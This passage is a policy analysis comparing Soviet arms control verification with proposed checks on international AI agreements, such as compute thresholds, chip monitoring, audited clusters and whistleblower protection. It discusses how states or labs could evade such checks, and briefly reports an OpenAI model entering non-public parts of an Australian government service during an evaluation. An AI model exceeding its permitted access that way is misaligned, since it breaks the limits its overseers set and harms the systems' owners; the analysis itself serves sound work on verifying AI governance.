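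The negotiators reached agreement by reducing what inspectors would see. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the Americans demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere". Moscow refused. American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept their own proposal either, even though they had no plan to cheat, because Soviet inspectors would learn too much about stealth technology and radar. In the second round, the Americans proposed monitoring a single factory with a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type without revealing the design of a permitted one.

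Coe and Vaynman cite memoirs and Politburo records in which Soviet leaders came to believe that the military was resisting inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that domestic political change can make arms control possible, and that states that had expected deception then take a calculated risk on agreements with intensive verification. Gorbachev's rise to power fits this pattern.

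Baker counts the INF system among those with no known major failure, though an undetected violation would not count. The record is worse after the inspections ended on schedule in 2001, leaving each side to rely on its own intelligence. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of having tested a banned cruise missile, and in 2019 the United States left the treaty.

Accepting inspectors at missile factories was good evidence about those missiles but almost none about anything else. When Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in December 1987, the Krasnoyarsk radar was still standing, and work on Novichok and biological weapons was continuing. Smithson, drawing on Ken Alibek and one other source, writes that Gorbachev also approved a five-year plan for new biological agents in the winter of 1987. Alibek learned of the leadership's decisions mostly secondhand, so this may be wrong. Even without that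 claim, the radar and the biological weapons work show that a state can keep one treaty scrupulously while breaking another.

### What the biological convention was still good for

By this reasoning, the Soviet signature on the BWC in 1972 should have reassured almost nobody, because a cheater risked so little by signing. A treaty can still be useful if it changes what members do or gives others grounds to complain.

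There is only modest evidence that the convention restrained Moscow. The need for secrecy made the programme harder to run, but the Politburo decided to destroy its stocks only when it expected inspectors under a different treaty. The convention probably did more to keep later British and American governments from restarting their own programmes.

A better argument for commitments is that they give other governments standing to protest. The ambassadors who protested in 1990 could accuse Moscow of breaking its word, and Soviet officials had to answer that they were complying. Other governments could not make the same accusation about the work on Novichok for most of the time before Russia signed the chemical treaty.

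Governments do not always use the standing a treaty gives them to protest violations. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to call out violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. Washington's silence over Biopreparat in 1990 and 1991 partly supports this, though it had other reasons to keep quiet. But Washington protested publicly over Krasnoyarsk until Moscow gave way.

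## What the Soviet cases imply for reassurance about AI

Governments' promises to one another about AI so far resemble the Biological Weapons Convention more than the INF Treaty, because governments have announced no way of checking them. In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold talks on AI in November, as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. By 17 November neither government had said publicly what would count as an incident, who would staff the channel or what should follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Two days later the leaders met again in Shenzhen and agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted in AsiaOne's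 *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

A government loses little by making that promise, because other governments cannot tell an officer who approves whatever a computer recommends from one who considers each recommendation. The incident channel is more useful, even if neither side can check the other's candour, because a warning could stop a government from mistaking an accident for an attack. Washington and Beijing have not said whether the channel would call for an alert after an event like the one in June 2026, when an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise.

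On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact", for Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026). Under the compact, humans would be able to tell when an AI system was going wrong and step in. Developers would disclose risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts would check how they managed the risks. The compact would also try to keep AI out of the hands of bad actors. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests AI models, is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami this month.

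### Declared training runs and monitored chips

Daley works through one of the more demanding agreements that researchers have proposed. The United States and China would each announce in advance any training run (the long computation that produces a model) above a set size. National laws would require laboratories and cloud companies to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly run secretariat would compare these records with lists of chips and ask for access if they did not match. The agreement would only give each country warning of what the other was doing, and neither would have to stop developing AI. Daley considers this weaker than a cap on capabilities, but still useful.

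Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, goes much further. As Gan (2026) summarises it in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the two countries would reach an agreement in 2029, pause development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and developers could train models only in audited computer clusters.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, start by proposing that each company log what its chips are doing and publish, perhaps every two weeks, how much computing went into making models more capable. An outside auditor would check the figures.

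These proposals build on earlier work. In a 2023 study, Baker drew on nuclear verification and stressed quick detection and rules that governments could update as the technology changed. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) grouped ten methods by what they require. Satellites and other intelligence sources need little or no help from the suspected state, inspections need its consent, and some methods need special rules for chips.

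### Boasts about progress and promises of safety

Laboratories and governments have reasons to exaggerate their progress in AI, as Khrushchev did with missiles. A boast can attract investors or discourage a rival, but it can also make the rival speed up.

Outsiders can check some of these claims far more easily than American analysts could check Khrushchev's, because anyone with access to a released model can test it. Claims about models that a laboratory has not released are harder to check. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text before the later stages of its training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with the same record for his company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

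Laboratories rarely publish such figures, and these are a real improvement on boasts. But the companies produced them, and foreign analysts with no better evidence may rely on them as American analysts relied on Khrushchev's date for mass production. If an agreement capped capabilities, a laboratory near the cap would be tempted to understate its progress rather than exaggerate it.

Promises of safety are even harder to check. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, reports that the AI Security Institute told Burnham in a letter that nobody yet has a dependable way to make a model do what its developers want every time. A government could therefore sincerely promise that its models were safe and be wrong, and inspectors might not discover the error. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, write that INF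 Treaty inspectors could tell a banned missile from a permitted one by measuring neutrons, but that AI researchers have no comparable way to measure whether a model will cause harm. For now, states can offer one another better evidence about what they have done, such as how many chips they have and which models they have trained, than about how safe those models are.

### Permitted and secret work in the same building

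Biopreparat used real civilian medicine as cover for weapons work. A computing cluster could provide similar cover, because the same chips may serve commercial products, scientific research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari point out in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that chemical inspectors check whether a substance is present, while AI inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous.

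Unlike fermenters, computers can keep detailed records of their work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record the data going into and out of a cluster without relying on a processor that both sides trust. This would give inspectors raw evidence of how the owner had used the chips, but it would not help them find an undeclared cluster. The Soviet declaration of 1987 listed the military's biological institutes but left out the production plants, so even perfect monitoring of the declared sites would have missed much of the programme.

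Someone must also classify the recorded work. Dean and Larsen count any work that makes models more capable as capabilities work, even if it also helps safety, and they acknowledge many borderline cases. They think basic logging would not be enough to verify a slowdown. They estimate that with extra measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6 percent of all computing, a company with a million chips could still misreport the work of 60,000.

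### Data centres that satellites can see

A large data centre is about as hard to hide as the Krasnoyarsk radar, since it needs a lot of power and cooling. Satellites could help governments count large sites, as they once helped count missile launchers. But the radar's location, direction and tilt revealed its purpose, while nothing on the outside of a data centre shows what its chips are computing.

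Negotiators could partly avoid this problem by writing rules about things satellites can see. If every data centre above a certain size had to be on a shared list, an unlisted one would be a violation whatever its owner used it for. The ABM Treaty nearly did this for radars, but it made an exception for space tracking, which let Moscow claim that a banned radar was built for that purpose. An AI agreement that exempted medical or defensive computing would encourage the same kind of false claim.

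Lying about a building in full view did not in itself violate the ABM Treaty. An AI agreement could require states to answer truthfully about how they use listed sites, which would make a false answer a violation. Other governments would still need evidence that the answer was false.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties. They found that all ten promises not to interfere with national technical means, and all seven bans on concealment, were in treaties between two states. They think similar protection in an AI treaty with many members would be new and useful.

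### Staying under a compute threshold

Many proposals rely on a compute threshold, which *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) defines as the amount of computing above which a violation becomes possible. It can be measured in total operations or operations per second. Like the lists of chemicals in the chemical weapons treaty, a threshold helps inspectors decide where to look but also shows cheaters what to avoid.

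AI developers can make a threshold obsolete without trying to cheat. Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used no more than 10^26 operations (1 followed by 26 zeros). As a rough illustration, suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the number of chips needed to finish such a run in that time would be:

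10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 32,000

An installation of that size would still be conspicuous. But if better methods could produce the same model with a tenth of the computing, 3,200 chips would be enough, and they would fit in an ordinary commercial data centre.

backslashN, a commenter on the online forum LessWrong, called Kaplan's figure very bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). Plan A would publish advances in AI research, on the assumption that every cluster large enough to exploit them would be monitored. Another user replied that Kaplan had written about most, not all, of the Claude models, so the largest may have used more. The reply is correct, but it does little to support the threshold if some of the smaller runs also produced frontier models.

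Daley separates problems that need different solutions. To find a secret cluster, states need better detection. If a developer spreads one training run over several companies or countries, states need shared accounts. As algorithms improve, a run can comply with the rule and still produce the kind of model the rule was meant to prevent, and monitoring can't solve this unless the threshold changes. Models can also gain abilities without a new training run, by using more computing when they answer questions.

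Pachocki has suggested that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they had reached an agreed milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Loss measures a result of training, so a laboratory could not get around a limit on it just by using less computing. But loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A laboratory could therefore stay within the limit and still build a much more capable model. Kaplan supports shared measures, but writes that a complete system would have to deal with the drawbacks of this one.

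The chemical treaty's general purpose criterion is a partial answer. It covers any poison meant as a weapon, whether or not the poison is on the treaty's lists. An AI agreement could similarly ban a dangerous capability however a state achieved it, and use a compute threshold only to decide which runs to inspect. Governments would first have to agree on what makes a capability dangerous. They would also have to revise the threshold much faster than the chemical treaty's members revised their lists, which they first changed 23 years after the treaty came into force.

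### Officials who depend on the laboratories

Gorbachev learned about the biological programme from an official who was partly responsible for it. Two days before his announcement, Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and asked what they were seeing in their research. He also had advice from the AI Security Institute, which gave him a source of information that Gorbachev lacked. But he still had to ask companies he might want to regulate about what was happening inside them.

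Outside evaluators can help, but companies may set conditions on their access. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, explaining that this evidence could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say where they depended on redacted material. But readers have to rely on METR's judgment of that material, and a foreign government might not trust an evaluator that needed the company's permission to see it.

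Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give evaluators from several organisations the same kind of access as its own risk assessment teams. Their access would be more useful to other states if the evaluators could report to those states, or to an international body, without Anthropic's approval.

Dean and Larsen warn that executives may lie in a company's disclosures, or may not know what their staff are hiding. They want legal penalties for false figures, so that chief executives and boards have a reason to find out whether they are true. Yeltsin never gave the managers of the biological programme a comparable reason to tell him the truth.

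### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

To check whether a training run stayed under a limit, monitors might need data on the number of chips, their connections and their workload. Daley argues that the same data would show how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks were. AI makes it easier to draw such conclusions from small pieces of information, and a government can store the data until it has better systems to analyse them. The inspected state therefore assumes the worst and allows less access. This leaves more doubt about whether it is complying, and opponents of the agreement at home use that to demand stricter checks, which would reveal still more.

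In Coe and Vaynman's terms, better analysis lowers both the minimum access a monitor needs and the maximum the inspected state can safely allow. Agreement becomes harder only if the maximum falls faster than the minimum. Daley gives good reasons to think this could happen, but no measurements to show that it does. The factory sensor under the INF Treaty shows that engineers can sometimes improve a check without exposing much else.

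Daley wants monitoring systems to separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and to let the inspected state see what data the monitors collected and kept. He calls this filterability. He cites research that reduced information leaks in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that such methods would work throughout an agreement against a determined state.

He also proposes that experts from both sides test possible ways of cheating before their governments commit to positions. This might make it harder for opponents to treat every imaginable evasion as fatal, as some did in the test-ban debate. An international group of scientists spent two decades on similar work for the later treaty banning all nuclear tests, but negotiators on AI would need results much sooner.

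### Layered monitoring and automatic triggers

Andersson Sundén and colleagues developed proposals at an April 2026 workshop, organised by Uppsala University, for a new international organisation that would continuously monitor power grids, chip exports and the use of cloud computing. It would inspect the largest sites routinely and others when something looked wrong. In the treaties they studied, inspectors from international organisations used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors from rival states, which suggests that a permanent organisation is better suited to this kind of monitoring.

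Their most original idea is that unusual computing activity should automatically trigger an inspection. They argue that governments tend not to demand one when the suspected violator has a powerful ally. Governments also hesitate for other reasons, as London and Washington did in 1990 when they wanted Gorbachev's agreement on Germany. With an automatic trigger, they would not have had to choose between accusing him and keeping quiet.

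Automatic triggers would also produce false alarms, since power use rises and falls for many innocent reasons. The yellow rain affair shows how much a confident accusation based on poor evidence can hurt the accuser, so an alarm should lead first to private questions. A trigger could not compel access either. Russia refused to admit inspectors to its military institutes, and it could have refused just as easily if an automatic trigger had prompted the request.

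The organisation might also struggle to recruit. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, from the same workshop, Wan, Tefera and colleagues examined 128 arms control agreements made between 1817 and 2021. Nearly 40 percent had no oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Wan and colleagues fear that controls on military AI will resemble the Biological Weapons Convention, with voluntary reports that nobody checks. They suggest that willing states start without the others, as 111 did when they signed the treaty banning cluster munitions. The United States, Russia and China stayed out of that treaty, so this approach would do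 little to reassure Washington and Beijing about each other's most advanced AI.

### How far the analogy holds

AI differs from Soviet weapons in ways that make reassurance harder. Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, but AI development is led by private companies, which have commercial secrets to protect. After the visits to Pfizer, the American drug industry helped to turn Washington against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention. But employees of an American AI company can resign and talk much more easily than Biopreparat's scientists could, though Chinese employees may find it harder.

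AI models are also easy to copy. The Soviet Union could remove its missiles from Cuba, but nobody can be sure of recalling a model once copies have spread. Daley concludes that monitors must detect a forbidden training run before it ends, because afterwards they can provide information but not warning. Monitoring chips remains a reasonable plan as long as dangerous models require large numbers of them, because chips cannot be copied as models can.

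AI also changes faster than the weapons that earlier treaties covered. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the chemical weapons treaty's procedures from 1997 still largely work, whereas AI capabilities develop in cycles of 6 to 24 months. Baker proposed updating the rules continually, but Gan's model shows a problem that remains even if the rules keep up.

In the model, a leading country pauses and its rival, six months behind, promises to pause as well. Computing capacity keeps doubling every six months, although neither side may use it to build stronger models. Gan assumes that the speed of research rises with the square root of the computing behind it, so the potential speed doubles every year. If the rival starts cheating two years into the pause, its own research begins at four times the speed it would have had at the start of the pause, and it catches up in 5.7 months instead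 of 12. The time falls by less than a factor of four partly because the rival also learns from the leader's existing work, which extra computing doesn't speed up.

As the catch-up time shrinks, the two countries need more monitoring to deter cheating, until monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to one of them. In Gan's main example, this happens when the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, about 19 months into the pause. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last almost 32 months. If it costs twice as much, the agreement cannot work even at the start. Plan A would need the agreement to last 60 months.

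Gan says these numbers are illustrative. The model also counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the harm to security from revealing secrets, which worries Daley. The general direction is more believable than the dates. Because growth in computing shortens the time, a pause that also limited new chips should last longer.

The most serious difference is how much a state could gain by getting ahead. Washington and Moscow could limit missiles partly because each accepted that it could not stop the other from destroying it, and a few extra missiles would not have changed this. A country that got far enough ahead in AI might keep its advantage permanently. In that case, as Daley concedes, the leader would have little reason to let its rival monitor it. Bessent has already called America's technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

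Gan's model assumes that a joint pause benefits both countries, because neither government can be sure a small lead would last and both would suffer from an AI catastrophe. If their leaders do not believe that a pause would benefit them, better verification will not persuade them to agree to one.

### What a useful reassurance would contain

If both governments did want an agreement, the Soviet cases suggest what to put in it. The table separates the historical evidence for each element from the evidence that it would work for AI.

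| Element | Evidence from the Soviet cases | Evidence for AI |
|---|---|---|
| A full list of chips and large data centres | Strong for large objects, which satellites found and counted | Large sites are visible, but small ones may escape notice |
| Protected records from listed clusters | Moderate, from the factory sensor under the INF Treaty | Early research, with no proof that it would work against a state |
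| Short-notice visits to sites that the host does not choose | Strong for missiles; Moscow never allowed them at its biological laboratories | No test yet between rival states |
| Thresholds that experts can revise quickly | Moderate, from the slow response to Novichok | A clear need, but no agreed measure of dangerous capability |
| Evaluators who report directly to governments | Moderate, from what Gorbachev and Yeltsin were not told | Companies still control much of what evaluators publish |
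| Protected whistleblowers | Strong that insiders reveal secrets, weak that they do so early | A proposal without a test between states |
| An agreed response to violations | Moderate, from the contrast between Krasnoyarsk and Biopreparat | Proposals only |

Insiders exposed the two weapons programmes that stayed secret longest, but only after about 18 and 20 years. Vladimir Pasechnik had to defect, and Vil Mirzayanov went to jail. To produce earlier warnings, an agreement would need to let employees report to an international body without their employer's permission, and offer them and their families somewhere safe to live. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) includes whistleblowers among 28 possible ways to check limits on AI research, along with search warrants and reviews of training code, but says some are not ready for use and others may turn out to be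 undesirable. Whistleblowers would be most valuable for research on algorithms, which satellites cannot see.

A government that planned to cheat might not honour its promise to protect whistleblowers. Whistleblowers may also become rarer as AI takes over more of the research, because a secret project that needed only a few people would have far fewer potential whistleblowers than the Soviet biological programme had. Anthropic now tracks how much of its own AI development is done by AI.

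The two governments should also agree on the consequences of a violation in advance, while neither knows which of them will commit it. Daley suggests a series of steps, such as extra inspections followed by loss of access to the other country's markets. The different outcomes over Krasnoyarsk and Biopreparat suggest that penalties help, although Gorbachev was also stronger during the earlier dispute, over Krasnoyarsk.

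Smaller penalties would also help because a government that values the agreement will be tempted to ignore violations if the only possible response is to end the agreement and resume the race.
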